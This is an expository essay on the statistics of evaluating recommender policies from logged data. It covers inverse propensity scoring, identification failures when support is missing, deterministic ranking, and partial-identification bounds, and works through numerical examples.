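# Limits of correcting selection effects in recommender logs

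## What a recommender log records and when preferences can be recovered from it

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person will see from a catalogue too large for anyone to read through, such as the next video, the top news story, or the advertisement beside a search result. Each time it shows something, the system stores the data it had about the person and the moment, what it showed, and what the person did next. Companies train the next version of the system on these records and also use them to predict how a different version would have performed. Both uses are difficult because the records contain reactions only to items the system showed, and it mostly showed items for which its model predicted a good reaction. Statisticians call such data missing not at random, meaning that whether a value is missing depends on the value itself.

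Under the right conditions, corrections for this kind of selection recover exactly the number a company wants. But often nobody can tell from the records alone whether those conditions hold.

### One row of the log

The log is the full set of these records. In *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) write each record as four entries: a context x (such as a user profile or a search query), the item a that the system showed, the reaction r (such as a click, a purchase or a rating), and the propensity π₀(a | x), the probability that the system would show that item in that context. The logging policy, π₀, is the rule that chose the items while the log was being collected, and it may involve chance. The target policy, π, is the rule whose results somebody wants to predict.

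According to *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026), technology firms do not routinely log the propensity. Finding it takes a lot of computation when the catalogue is large, and many algorithms draw an item from a distribution without calculating that item's probability.

The information missing from the log is easiest to describe with potential outcomes, a notation from the statistics of experiments. Y(a) is the reaction a user would have to item a on a given visit. Every item in the catalogue has its own Y(a) on that visit, whether or not the system shows it, but the log contains only the Y(a) of the item shown. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) compares showing an item to giving a patient a drug, because the doctor learns how the patient did on that drug but not how the same patient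 would have done on another.

The value of a target policy is the average reaction it would draw:

V(π) = E( Σₐ π(a | x) · Y(a) )

Here E means the average over visits, and the sum runs over the catalogue. If reactions are clicks, coded 1 or 0, V(π) is a click rate.

### Reweighting the log

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) estimates that value from n rows of a log that a different policy produced:

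V̂(π) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ( π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ) ) · rᵢ

Each reaction counts in proportion to how much more often the target policy would have shown the item than the logging policy did. Take a system with one context and two items. The logging policy shows A on 80% of visits and B on 20%, and the target policy would swap those shares. After 10,000 visits the log might look like this:

| Item | Times shown | Clicks | Weight | Weighted clicks |
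|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 800 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 200 |
| B | 2,000 | 600 | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 | 2,400 |

The raw click rate in the log is 14%. The IPS estimate is 2,600 / 10,000, or 26%. This is correct because users click A 10% of the time and B 30% of the time, so a policy that shows A on a fifth of visits and B on the rest has a click rate of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%. IPS works because B appears in the log in proportion to its propensity, and dividing by the propensity cancels that out. With a single context, an analyst could skip the formula and average the clicks for each item. In a real log, hardly any context occurs twice, so averaging within each context isn't practical, but the weights still work.

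Schnabel and colleagues tested the formula on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, in a version where they had every user's rating of every film and could hide most of them. They revealed about 5%, with probabilities that copied how often each star rating appears in the original data. Then they scored some deliberately faulty predictors. One took a batch of 1-star films for 5-star films, and another made the same mistake with 4-star films, which is plainly the lesser fault. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026. A plain average over the revealed ratings put them at 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictor looked about fifteen times better. IPS gave 0.102 and 0.026. (In this experiment Schnabel and colleagues had set the propensities themselves. When users pick which films to rate, somebody has to estimate the propensities, and the guarantee is then only as good as the estimates.)

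The correction adds noise. In the two-item example, each click on B counts four times, so a few chance clicks can change the result considerably. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 9.5 percentage points after 100 visits, 0.95 after 10,000 and 0.095 after a million. This is estimation error, which shrinks with more visits.

### Two worlds with one log

Suppose the system always shows A, and users click it 10% of the time. Somebody proposes always showing B instead. This change would triple the click rate if users would click B 30% of the time, but would cut it by four fifths if they would click B only 2% of the time.

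The two worlds produce the same log, in which every row shows A and a tenth of the rows have a click. Any estimator computed from the log therefore gives the same estimate in both worlds. IPS returns zero, since the target policy gives A no weight and no row shows B. A predictive model fitted to the log has no data on B, so its estimate for B depends on its functional form. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, call the assumption that such extrapolation is accurate "strong and unverifiable". The safest single guess is 16%, which is wrong by 14 points in either world, and more rows like these would not reduce that error.

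This is a failure of identification. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, fix it uniquely. In *A general theory of identification*, Basse and Bojinov (2020) define a quantity as identified if it has the same value in every possible state of the world that would produce the observed distribution of data. Here it has at least two values, 2% and 30%. In one of their examples, which is the general form of this problem, an analyst knows the distribution of the recorded outcomes and how often outcomes are recorded, and wants the distribution of the unrecorded ones.

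In 1949, the economist Tjalling Koopmans distinguished identification problems from problems of statistical inference by asking what a researcher who knew the distribution behind the data perfectly still could not infer. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, draws the practical lesson that more data of the same kind do not help with an identification problem, and that the only remedies are stronger assumptions or data of a different kind.

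One remedy is to assume that B draws as many clicks as A. This puts the value of the proposal at 10%, but the analyst can never test that figure with this system's logs. The better remedy is to show B on 1% of visits, chosen at random. After 100,000 visits, B will have been shown about 1,000 times and clicked around 20 times in one world and 300 in the other, which is enough to tell the two worlds apart.

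### Four conditions

IPS succeeded in the two-item example because four conditions held. Analysts of logs usually state two of them, support and the absence of hidden confounders, and leave the other two implicit in their notation.

Support, also called positivity or overlap, is the condition that the always-A system violates:

π₀(a | x) > 0 whenever π(a | x) > 0

The logging policy must have some chance of showing each item in every context where the target policy might show it. This is the only one of the four conditions that an analyst can check from an ordinary log, provided the log includes propensities. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the average of the IPS weights has an expected value of 1 minus the share of the target policy's choices that fall on items the logging policy never shows. In the table above, the weights average (8,000 × 0.25 + 2,000 × 4) / 10,000 = 1, so nothing is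 missing. In the always-A log, with a target policy that shows A and B equally often, every weight is 0.5, so the average is also 0.5 and the log has no data for half of the target policy's choices.

The check can also fail because wrongly recorded propensities push the average away from 1. An item with a propensity of one in a million will probably not appear in 10,000 rows, so in a log of that size it looks just like an item with a propensity of zero. The guarantee that Sachdeva and colleagues give for finite logs weakens as the smallest nonzero propensity shrinks. We also can't learn from a failed check how users would react to the missing items.

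The next condition rules out unobserved confounders, things outside the recorded context that affect both what a user sees and how the user reacts:

Y(a) ⊥ A | x, for every item a

A is the item actually shown, and ⊥ means "is independent of". Among users with the same recorded context, those who saw an item must be just as inclined to like it as those who did not. *Reconsidering Learning Objectives in Unbiased Recommendation with Unobserved Confounders* (Xiao, Chen and Wang, 2023) uses personal finances to show how this condition can fail. A user's finances affect their feedback, but privacy rules often keep this information out of the data, and a system that ignores it recommends too many cheap items. Athey and colleagues give an example from chatbots. People who ask about homework get more factual answers and are also more engaged, so factual answers correlate with engagement, but adding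 facts might not increase engagement for someone asking about a relationship.

An analyst cannot confirm this condition from the log alone. Testing it directly would require comparing how two groups react to an item, those who saw it and those who did not, and the log lacks the second group's reactions. Engineers can sometimes guarantee the condition by having the system choose each item at random, with probabilities that depend only on the recorded context, so that nothing unrecorded can influence the choice. Recommender operators should be able to do this, since in principle they have every input to every recommendation, but *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) shows that common engineering practices reintroduce confounding.

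As a partial workaround, Athey and colleagues propose logging one item that the algorithm could have shown but did not, along with the ratio of the two items' probabilities. The random choice within that pair is then a small experiment, even if hidden factors determined which pair the algorithm was considering. It estimates the average effect of content that has some feature over content that lacks it, for the pairs this algorithm happens to generate. It would not give V(π) for an arbitrary new policy π.

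No interference means that a user's reaction depends on what that user saw and on nobody else's recommendations:

Yᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) = Yᵢ(aᵢ)

The left side allows the reaction on visit i to depend on the items shown on all n visits. Under the condition, only the item shown on visit i matters. The condition fails when users compete for something scarce. If a rental site shows a good flat to a single visitor, that visitor may well book it, but if the site shows it to everybody, only one of them can. A randomized log allows some tests of the condition. For example, an analyst who knows which users are friends can compare people whose friends saw A with people whose friends saw B. But the target policy would apply to everyone at once, and a log in which only a small share of visitors saw the flat has no data from a day when all of them saw it.

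The last condition is that users behave the same way whichever policy is running:

Yᵢ(a; π) = Yᵢ(a; π₀), and the distribution of contexts x is the same under π as under π₀

A user who violates this condition is policy-reactive. For example, someone who has noticed that one click on a celebrity story brings a week of celebrity stories may stop clicking on them, but would click freely on a site that did not respond that way. Even a visitor who reacts to each item as before may come less often under a duller policy, which changes the mix of contexts. A log from a single policy contains only reactions under that policy, so it cannot show whether this condition holds. A company can run two policies on randomly divided groups of users for long enough to see whether their habits diverge, but this requires a new experiment, and the results are informative only about those two policies.

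Khan and colleagues assume these last two conditions without stating them. They write the reaction as Yᵢ(a), which depends on a single item and not on the policy, and they treat visits as independent draws from one fixed distribution. Most work on the subject makes similar assumptions, which are reasonable simplifications for many problems. Randomizing the recommendations ensures support and removes confounding, but it does not make these assumptions true.

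### Clicks and what people want

If all four conditions hold and the log is enormous, V(π) is known almost exactly. If the reactions are clicks, V(π) is a click rate. The theory so far gives no reason to think that users would also be glad of what they clicked on.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest may be hoping that the host will take it away. In the paper's model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, there is a probability p that the impulsive side carries on to the next one and a probability q that the reflective side still wants more. If p is 0 and q is 0.9, an average session lasts ten items and the user wanted all ten. If p is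 5/6 and q is 0.8, an average session also lasts ten items, but the user wanted only five and drifted through the rest. A platform that judges itself by average session length would count the two users as equally satisfied. This is another form of the two-world problem, and randomization does not solve it. An A/B test (a randomized comparison of two versions of a product) can show that a change lengthens sessions, but not whether it raised q or p. The paper assumes throughout that the platform cares only about its users' welfare, so the problem arises even when the platform's interests match theirs.

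There is also field evidence for this theoretical gap. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, collected tweets for 806 Twitter users in February 2023, ten from each user's engagement-ranked timeline and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. For each tweet, they asked whether the user wanted to be shown tweets like it. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had selected. Yet Twitter's own randomized experiments, cited in the paper, had found that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the platform. The effect on engagement was identified about as well as such effects can be, but it was a poor guide to what people said they wanted, at least for politics.

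How well a log reflects people's preferences depends heavily on which reactions it counts. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X professed with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their own values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, but the correlation was −0.15 for the values that the ranking algorithm amplified. Likes and reposts matched people's values. Replies barely did, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, presumably because people reply to argue. X's published code has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Replies made up under 7% of the engagements in the study, so the result for them rests on few events, and Epstein and colleagues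 present the idea that angry replies lead to misaligned feeds as a hypothesis still to be tested.

Declared interests seem to be an incomplete record of what people prefer, so clicks that differ from them are not necessarily distortions. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the declared interests of 698 news readers with their clicks. For 77% of readers, the most-clicked category was among the interests they had declared, but the overlap between declared and most-read categories was low, averaging 0.23 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. People are fairly good at naming their main interest but leave out much of what they go on to read, and they probably don't regret all of it.

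Some preferences never show up in behaviour. A person can click on celebrity gossip every evening while wishing to be someone who doesn't. Philosophers call this wish a second-order preference, meaning a preference about one's own preferences. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that behavioural data cannot reveal such preferences, so a recommender meant to respect them could hardly avoid asking users about them. Asking produces another log, in which each row records an answer instead of a click. The same four conditions apply to this log, and most users never answer.

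## Deterministic ranking and the items a system never shows

Many large platforms rank in much the same way as the always-A system. A feed or video app typically predicts several reactions to each candidate item (a like, a share, a long view), multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight, adds up the results and sorts the items by their totals. In *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024) call this procedure "exceedingly common" and cite public accounts of the systems at Facebook and TikTok and the exact weights that Twitter published. Because sorting involves no chance, this kind of logging policy is deterministic. Given the same context and predictions, it returns the same list every time, so that list has a propensity of 1 and every other list has a propensity of 0.

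Platforms have good reasons to rank deterministically. As *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out, the logging policy serves real users, so a company wants it to give them a good experience. Any departure from the sorted list means showing them something the model predicts they will like less. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, add that choosing randomly from a very large catalogue is inefficient and risky. Random ranking also takes more engineering work. According to *Unbiased Offline Evaluation for Learning to Rank with Business Rules*, finding the propensities of an inherently random ranker requires computationally intensive simulation, in which the system draws many possible rankings. Advertising auctions are deterministic by rule, because the ad with the highest score wins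 the slot. Yeom, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Determinism*, a study from the South Korean internet company NAVER, write that business and performance constraints often rule out randomizing these auctions.

### Three items and six rankings

Tanaka and colleagues illustrate the resulting problem with a single context and three items, which a policy can rank in six ways. The logging policy always shows the ranking 1-2-3. The target policy would choose among five of the six rankings.

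| Ranking | Logging policy | Target policy | Weight | Clicks per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 1-3-2 | 0 | 0.3 | undefined | 1.2 |
| 2-1-3 | 0 | 0.3 | undefined | 1.8 |
| 2-3-1 | 0 | 0.1 | undefined | 1.1 |
| 3-1-2 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.9 |
| 3-2-1 | 0 | 0.2 | undefined | 0.9 |

The last column adds up the click probabilities that Tanaka and colleagues assign to the items in each ranking. An analyst who had only the log would know only the first figure, 1.5. The logging policy never shows the other five rankings, so their weights would require dividing by zero. This doesn't matter for 3-1-2, which the target policy never shows either, but the other four make up 90% of what the target policy would show. The target policy's true value is 1.34 clicks per visit, while the IPS estimate is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15.

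Analysts of rankings often work with single positions instead, weighting each click by how often the two policies put the clicked item in that position. The target policy puts item 1 first in two rankings, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.3, so the weight for item 1 in first position is 0.4.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position | 0.4 | undefined | undefined |
| Second position | undefined | 0.3 | undefined |
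| Third position | undefined | undefined | 0.4 |

Six of the nine weights are still undefined, and the estimate rises only to 0.55 clicks. This method also assumes that users react to an item in a given position the same way regardless of the items around it. That assumption is false in the example, where users click item 1 in first position 80% of the time when item 2 comes next, but only 50% of the time when item 3 does. A compromise is to assume that people read from the top down, so that only the items above can affect a click, which gives an estimate of 0.39.

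### The size of the error

Sachdeva and colleagues derive exactly how far off IPS is when support fails. Write U(x) for the set of items that the logging policy never shows in context x, and m(x, a) for the average reaction to item a in that context. (For a ranking system, "item" can mean a whole list.) The propensities cancel as before, but only for items outside U(x), so the average IPS estimate is

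E( Σ π₀(a | x) · ( π(a | x) / π₀(a | x) ) · m(x, a) ) = E( Σ π(a | x) · m(x, a) ), summing over a outside U(x)

The true value V(π) is the same sum taken over every item. The difference between the two is the bias:

bias = −E( Σ π(a | x) · m(x, a) ), summing over a in U(x)

IPS therefore counts every reaction to an unsupported item as zero, however long the log. In the ranking example the bias is −1.19 clicks.

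Yeom and colleagues consider the case where the target policy is also deterministic. Each weight is then 1 where the two policies agree and 0 where they differ, so the IPS estimate of the new policy's click rate can never exceed the logging policy's click rate in the log. A better new policy therefore looks worse than the logging policy, or at best equally good. Tanaka and colleagues ran 100 simulated trials in which the new policy was better than the logging policy, and the standard estimators never selected it.

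### Learning from unlimited data

Companies also use logs to choose among many candidate policies, for example by training a model to maximize the estimated value. To measure the danger, Sachdeva and colleagues define support divergence, the share of a policy's choices that fall on items the logging policy never shows:

D(π | π₀) = E( Σ π(a | x) ), summing over a in U(x)

In the ranking example, D is 0.9. (The average weight is 0.1, and the check on average weights described earlier estimates 1 − D.)

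Suppose rewards can range from r_min, which is zero or more, up to r_max, and the candidates include the logging policy itself. The theorem of Sachdeva and colleagues is that for some pattern of user reactions, a company that picks the candidate with the highest IPS estimate can end up with a policy that falls short of the best candidate by at least

(r_max − r_min) · max D

even with infinite data. Here max D is the largest support divergence among the candidates. The proof constructs the pattern. Let every item that the system shows earn r_min, and every item that it never shows earn r_max. The IPS estimate for a policy is then r_min · (1 − D), and no candidate scores higher than one that sticks to the items already on display. The company keeps a policy worth r_min, though the candidate with the largest D would have earned r_min + (r_max − r_min) · D.

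Sachdeva and colleagues also give an example of the opposite mistake, in which the company adopts a bad policy because it is untested. Rewards run from −1 to 0, and a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. Suppose the log fully supports the good policy, so IPS values it correctly, but the bad policy has a support divergence of 0.6. If each of the bad policy's unsupported choices is worth −1, those choices account for −0.6 of its value. IPS counts them as zero, so it estimates the bad policy's value at −0.1, the same as the good policy's. With a slightly larger divergence, IPS can rate the bad policy higher.

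Adding 1 to every reward in this example would change nothing about the users. But the unsupported items would then be worth 0, so IPS would correctly estimate the policies' new values of 0.9 and 0.3. Whether IPS undervalues or overvalues unsupported items depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. In one experiment, Sachdeva and colleagues shifted the rewards from a 0-to-1 scale to a −1-to-0 scale, and plain IPS learned much worse policies.

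### Three responses and their prices

The most direct response is to forbid the new policy from showing anything the old one never showed. Its support divergence is then zero, and IPS is unbiased. However, if the best item for some context lacks support, the policy can never show it there, even if the log contains plenty of evidence from similar items in similar contexts. Enforcing the rule also takes a lot of computation, because the system has to work out at every visit what the old policy would have shown, and after several rounds of retraining it has to do this for every old policy in the chain. With a deterministic log the rule is useless, since it only permits the choice the system already makes in each context.

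Another option is to fill in the missing rewards. The bias then equals the average error of the filled-in values, weighted by how often the target policy would choose each unsupported item. The cautious choice is the lowest possible reward, which favors policies that avoid unsupported items and is identical to plain IPS when the lowest reward is zero. Repeating the estimate with the highest possible reward gives a range for the target policy's value. Alternatively, a regression model trained on the log can predict the missing rewards. The widely used doubly robust estimator, which combines such a model with IPS weights, does this automatically, because on unsupported items only the model's prediction is left. Errors in those predictions can't be detected from the log, since it contains no rewards for those items.

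Sachdeva and colleagues prefer their third response, which admits only policies whose support divergence stays below a chosen limit κ. This limits the bias, which can't exceed 0.1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and κ = 0.1. The method needs no reward model and no access to the old policy beyond the logged propensities. However, some bias remains, and the search excludes policies very different from the old one, including any that would be much better. If the log is deterministic, the new policy may replace the system's usual choice on up to a share κ of visits, but the log has no data on which replacements would do well in those contexts.

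The researchers compared the three responses on two datasets for which they knew the reward of every action. One was a set of images with ten possible labels, which they turned into a log by letting a policy guess each image's label and recording only whether the guess was right. The other came from credit-card transactions. Forbidding unsupported actions did poorly, probably because it often removed the best action. Restricting the policies and using the doubly robust estimator both did well. But when the researchers gave the regression model fewer input features, the doubly robust estimator got much worse, while policy restriction was unaffected. I would not rely too heavily on this ranking, because it comes from only two datasets, and neither recorded users reacting to recommendations.

 

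Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, object that the best policy may lie far from the supported items. They conclude that when many items lack support, old data cannot remove the bias unless the analyst has learned every item's reward model. Their method collects the missing data by showing the unsupported items to some new users.

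### Using the randomness of clicks

Tanaka and colleagues try to avoid new data collection by taking the randomness from the users. Even if the list never changes, people sometimes click the first item and sometimes scroll down to the third. Their estimator, click-based IPS, applies to rewards that follow a click, such as a purchase or time spent watching. Let C(a) be 1 if the user clicks item a and 0 otherwise, and let R(a) be the reward that would follow a click. The estimate is

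V̂(π) = (1/n) · Σᵢ Σₐ ( p(xᵢ, a, π) / p(xᵢ, a, π₀) ) · Cᵢ(a) · Rᵢ(a)

where p(x, a, π) is the probability that a user in context x clicks item a under policy π, averaged over the rankings that π might show. In the three-item example, users click item 3 on 20% of visits under the logging policy and would click it on 48% under the target policy, so its weight is 2.4. The weights for items 1 and 2 are 0.59 and 0.78. (The paper prints 0.69 for item 1, but its own click probabilities give 0.59.) No weight is undefined, although the logging policy is as deterministic as before.

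The estimator is unbiased under two conditions. The first is click support, which requires users to have some chance of clicking an item under the logging policy if they have some chance of clicking it under the target policy. The second is that the average reward R(a) depends on the item and the context, not on the other items in the list or their order.

The proof works only if the second condition holds among the people who click, but the paper's formula for that condition is weaker because it averages over all users. Suppose a fifth of visitors want item 3 enough to scroll down for it, and each spends €10. If the item moved to the top, another two fifths would click out of curiosity and buy nothing. Revenue would be €2 per visit in either position. But the click probability would triple, from 20% to 60%, so the estimator triples the revenue and predicts €6. The log contains purchases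 only from people keen enough to click, which is the same kind of selection effect that the weights are supposed to correct.

Tanaka and colleagues simulated logs of 500 to 4,000 visits from a deterministic policy, trained a small neural network on each log to estimate the click probabilities, and compared each method's estimates of policy value with the true values. Click-based IPS had a much smaller error than the other methods at every log size, and came close to a version that used the true click probabilities. Its error grew only slightly when the reward for an item depended on its neighbours. When the logging policy was random for most users, the older position-by-position estimator did equally well.

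These simulations had six items and six positions, so every user saw every item and only the order varied. An item that the system never shows gets no clicks, so C(a) is 0 in every row and the item adds nothing to the estimate, whatever weight the neural network produces. Plain IPS makes the same error. Tanaka and colleagues also ran a test with data from the video app Kuaishou, using simulated clicks and ten videos for six positions, so each list left out four videos. Click-based IPS was noticeably biased in this test, which they attribute to the failure of click support, though it still beat the other estimators. A real catalogue may have millions of items for a few dozen positions, so each list would leave out almost all of them.

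### Where the click probabilities come from

Even for items that every user sees, the weights depend on numbers that the log does not contain. In the three-item example, the log gives the click probabilities for the ranking 1-2-3, which are 80%, 50% and 20%. The target policy's click probabilities also depend on four rankings that no user has seen, so they have to come from a model. If the reward is the click itself, with R(a) = 1 for every item, the log adds almost nothing, because multiplying an observed click rate of 20% by 48/20 returns the model's prediction of 48%.

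Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded*, show why such a model can fail. They study a common type that adds a score for how much attention a position attracts to a score for the item's relevance, then converts the sum into a click probability. One version of this model attributes the 80%, 50% and 20% click rates entirely to position, so the items are equally appealing and item 3 would get 80% at the top. Another version attributes them entirely to the items, so item 3 would get 20% in any position. Both versions fit the log perfectly, as do infinitely many mixtures of the two.

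Hager and colleagues prove that the ambiguity disappears if the log shows some items in more than one position for the same query, with enough overlap to link all the positions. For example, three positions are linked if one item has appeared in positions 1 and 2 and another in positions 2 and 3. In a deterministic log without such swaps, the model is still approximately identified if similar items appear in different positions and relevance changes smoothly with an item's features. Both results assume that the model describes user behaviour correctly. When it doesn't, the logging policy can make the errors worse, particularly if the model's mistakes are related to where the system places items.

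Differences between contexts are therefore the main source of information in a deterministic log. Item 3 may be at the bottom for one user and at the top for a similar user, and a model can apply what it learned from the second user to the first. Yeom and colleagues use a similar idea for auctions. An ad's score either wins or loses a given auction, but the competing ads vary between auctions, so they estimate the distribution of the highest rival score and use it to derive a nonzero substitute for the propensity. In a two-week comparison with a live A/B test, their method correctly predicted the direction of the change in click rates 92% of the time. That is useful for deciding what to launch, but it does not establish that the substitute propensities are correct, and Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the estimated distribution could bias the result.

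*Off-Policy Evaluation with General Logging Policies* goes further and proves that its estimates converge to the true value for a class of logging policies that includes some deterministic ones. No such proof can cover every deterministic policy without further assumptions, because the always-A log is the same whether users would click B 2% of the time or 30%. So Tanaka and colleagues' claim that evaluation can be accurate under deterministic logging holds for reordering items that users already see, if the click model is right. Click-based IPS, like ordinary IPS, has no data on items outside the list.

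### Support on paper

Some systems choose items at random but with extremely unequal probabilities. A softmax policy, for instance, shows each item with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score, so no propensity is exactly zero and the support condition holds. But if the policy chooses between two items whose scores differ by 9.2, the lower-scoring one has a propensity of about 1 in 10,000.

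Suppose that this weaker item is B, that users would click it 30% of the time, and that the target policy always shows it. A log of 10,000 visits will contain B about once, and each click on B gets a weight of 10,000. The IPS estimate is therefore equal to the number of clicks on B, expressed in units of 100%:

| Clicks on B in the log | Estimated click rate | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 74% |
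| 1 | 100% | 22% |
| 2 or more | 200% or more | 4% |

The average of these estimates over many logs is 30%, so IPS is unbiased, but no single log can produce an estimate near 30%. The standard error is 55 percentage points, and reducing it to one point would take about 30 million visits. If the system showed A and B equally often, about 5,100 visits would be enough, which is why the usual remedy is to randomize deliberately, with reasonably large probabilities.

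Analysts often limit the noise by capping the weights. With a cap of 100, the average estimate in this example falls to 0.3%, close to the zero that IPS would give if the system never showed B. The cap reduces variance but brings back the bias caused by missing support. Sachdeva and colleagues avoided this issue in their experiments by setting every propensity below 0.01 to zero, so we can learn little from their results about logs with many tiny propensities.

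Any particular ranking has a tiny propensity, even when the ranker is completely random. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to fill ten positions from 100 items, so each list has a propensity of about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰, and the log will almost never contain the list that a new policy would show. But the chance that a given item appears in a given position is 1 in 100, which is large enough to work with. The position-by-position estimators use these larger probabilities, but they rely on assumptions about how people read a list.

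A useful warning sign is the effective sample size, which Jeunen and colleagues describe as the number of visits under the target policy itself that would be as informative as the weighted log. A common formula is

effective sample size = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of row i. The 10,000 rows of the two-item log in the first section are worth about 3,100. In the softmax example, a log that happens to contain B once has an effective sample size of 1.

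Jeunen and colleagues met this problem at ShareChat, an Indian social media company, despite having randomized data from 4.5 million users. For three weeks they had varied the weights the ranking formula gives its predictions. Hardly any user had received the exact new setting they wanted to evaluate, so they also included users with similar settings, counting closer matches more heavily. For user retention, the confidence intervals were wide enough to include a 300% improvement, which they considered impossible for any change to recommendations. They got a usable estimate only after replacing retention with a less noisy measure derived from past A/B tests. A live test on 6.4 million users then confirmed an improvement in that measure.

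## Bounds on unseen outcomes from Yahoo's front page

When a log lacks support, an analyst can still rule out some answers and report the full range of values consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. Statisticians call this partial identification. Checking such a range against the truth requires a case where the missing reactions are known, and Khan and colleagues built one from an old Yahoo log.

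Over ten days in May 2009, Yahoo recorded visits in which the featured position on its front page showed an article drawn uniformly at random from a hand-picked pool. Each row of the log has five numbers describing the user, five describing the article, and whether the user clicked. Because the draw was uniform, the log can be used to evaluate any policy that chooses from that pool.

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) used more than 33 million events from this part of the page to test a new recommender without running it on live visitors. The recommender drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard algorithm that ignored differences between users. The test method, which *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) analyses in detail, keeps a row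 of the log only if the new recommender would have picked the article that the visitor saw. Because that article was chosen at random, the kept rows are a fair sample of what the recommender would have met live. However, with 20 articles in the pool, the method discards 95% of the rows.

Uniform randomization also costs the site clicks, so Khan and colleagues asked how much Yahoo could have learned from a more selective log.

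### A log with a known gap

The experiment used a single hour of Yahoo front-page data, 16,628 visits, so that the pool of articles stayed fixed. One user feature and one article feature were each positively correlated with clicking. A threshold T defines each policy. Users whose value for that user feature is above T get a random article from the whole pool, and everyone else gets a random article from the half that scores higher on the article feature.

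Khan and colleagues then simulated a log in which Yahoo had used T = 0.5 by keeping a matching subsample of 10,086 visits. From this reduced log, they tried to predict the click rate at lower thresholds, such as 0.3. At that threshold, users between 0.3 and 0.5 would be shown the weaker half of the article pool, which they never see in the reduced log. The researchers could check their predictions because the full random data include such users' reactions to those articles.

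### Assuming only that clicks lie between 0 and 1

The value of a target policy is the sum of two parts:

V(π) = V₁ + V₂

V₁ = E( Σ π(a | x) · m(x, a) ), summing over a outside U(x)

V₂ = E( Σ π(a | x) · m(x, a) ), summing over a in U(x)

As before, m(x, a) is the average reaction to an item, and U(x) is the set of unsupported items. V₁ is identified, and IPS estimates it. V₂ is not, but a click rate can't be below 0 or above 1. Putting 0 and then 1 in place of every unknown m(x, a) gives

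V₁ ≤ V(π) ≤ V₁ + D

where D is the target policy's support divergence. This is the Manski bound, after the economist Charles Manski, who published bounds of this kind in 1990.

In the system that always shows A, users click it 10% of the time. If a proposal shows B on a tenth of visits and A on the rest, V₁ is 0.9 × 10% = 9% and D is 10%, so the proposal's click rate is between 9% and 19%. The rate would be 9.2% if users click B 2% of the time, and 12% if they click it 30% of the time.

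The current click rate, 10%, is also inside the interval, as it always will be with a deterministic log. The lower bound assumes no clicks on the visits where the new policy would choose differently from the current one, so it can't be above the current rate. The upper bound assumes a click on every such visit, so it can't be below the current rate. So without further assumptions, a deterministic log can never show that a new policy beats the current one.

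### Assuming that similar users react similarly

Khan and colleagues narrow the range by limiting how quickly reactions to an article can change from one user to another:

|m(x, a) − m(x′, a)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

Here d measures the distance between users, and the analyst chooses the number L. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. If L is 0.5, the click rates of two users at a distance of 0.1 can differ by at most 5 percentage points for the same article.

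The log then limits the unseen reactions. Let x be a user who never gets article a, and let the xⱼ be users who sometimes do. A model fitted to the log estimates their click rates, m̂(xⱼ, a). The bounds for the unseen user are

lower = the larger of 0 and maxⱼ ( m̂(xⱼ, a) − L · d(x, xⱼ) )

upper = the smaller of 1 and minⱼ ( m̂(xⱼ, a) + L · d(x, xⱼ) )

Suppose three users in the log sometimes saw the article, and L is 0.5:

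| User in the log | Estimated click rate | Distance from the unseen user | Range for the unseen user |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6% | 0.10 | 1% to 11% |
| Q | 9% | 0.12 | 3% to 15% |
| R | 4% | 0.30 | 0% to 19% |

The unseen user's click rate has to fall within all three ranges, so it is between 3% and 11%. The lower limit comes from Q, who has the highest click rate but isn't the nearest user.

To bound the policy's value, the analyst averages these limits over the unsupported choices, multiplies by the share of choices that are unsupported, and adds V₁. If V₁ is 4%, a tenth of the policy's choices lack support, and each of those has limits of 3% and 11%, the policy's value is between 4.3% and 5.1%. The Manski bound would be 4% to 14%.

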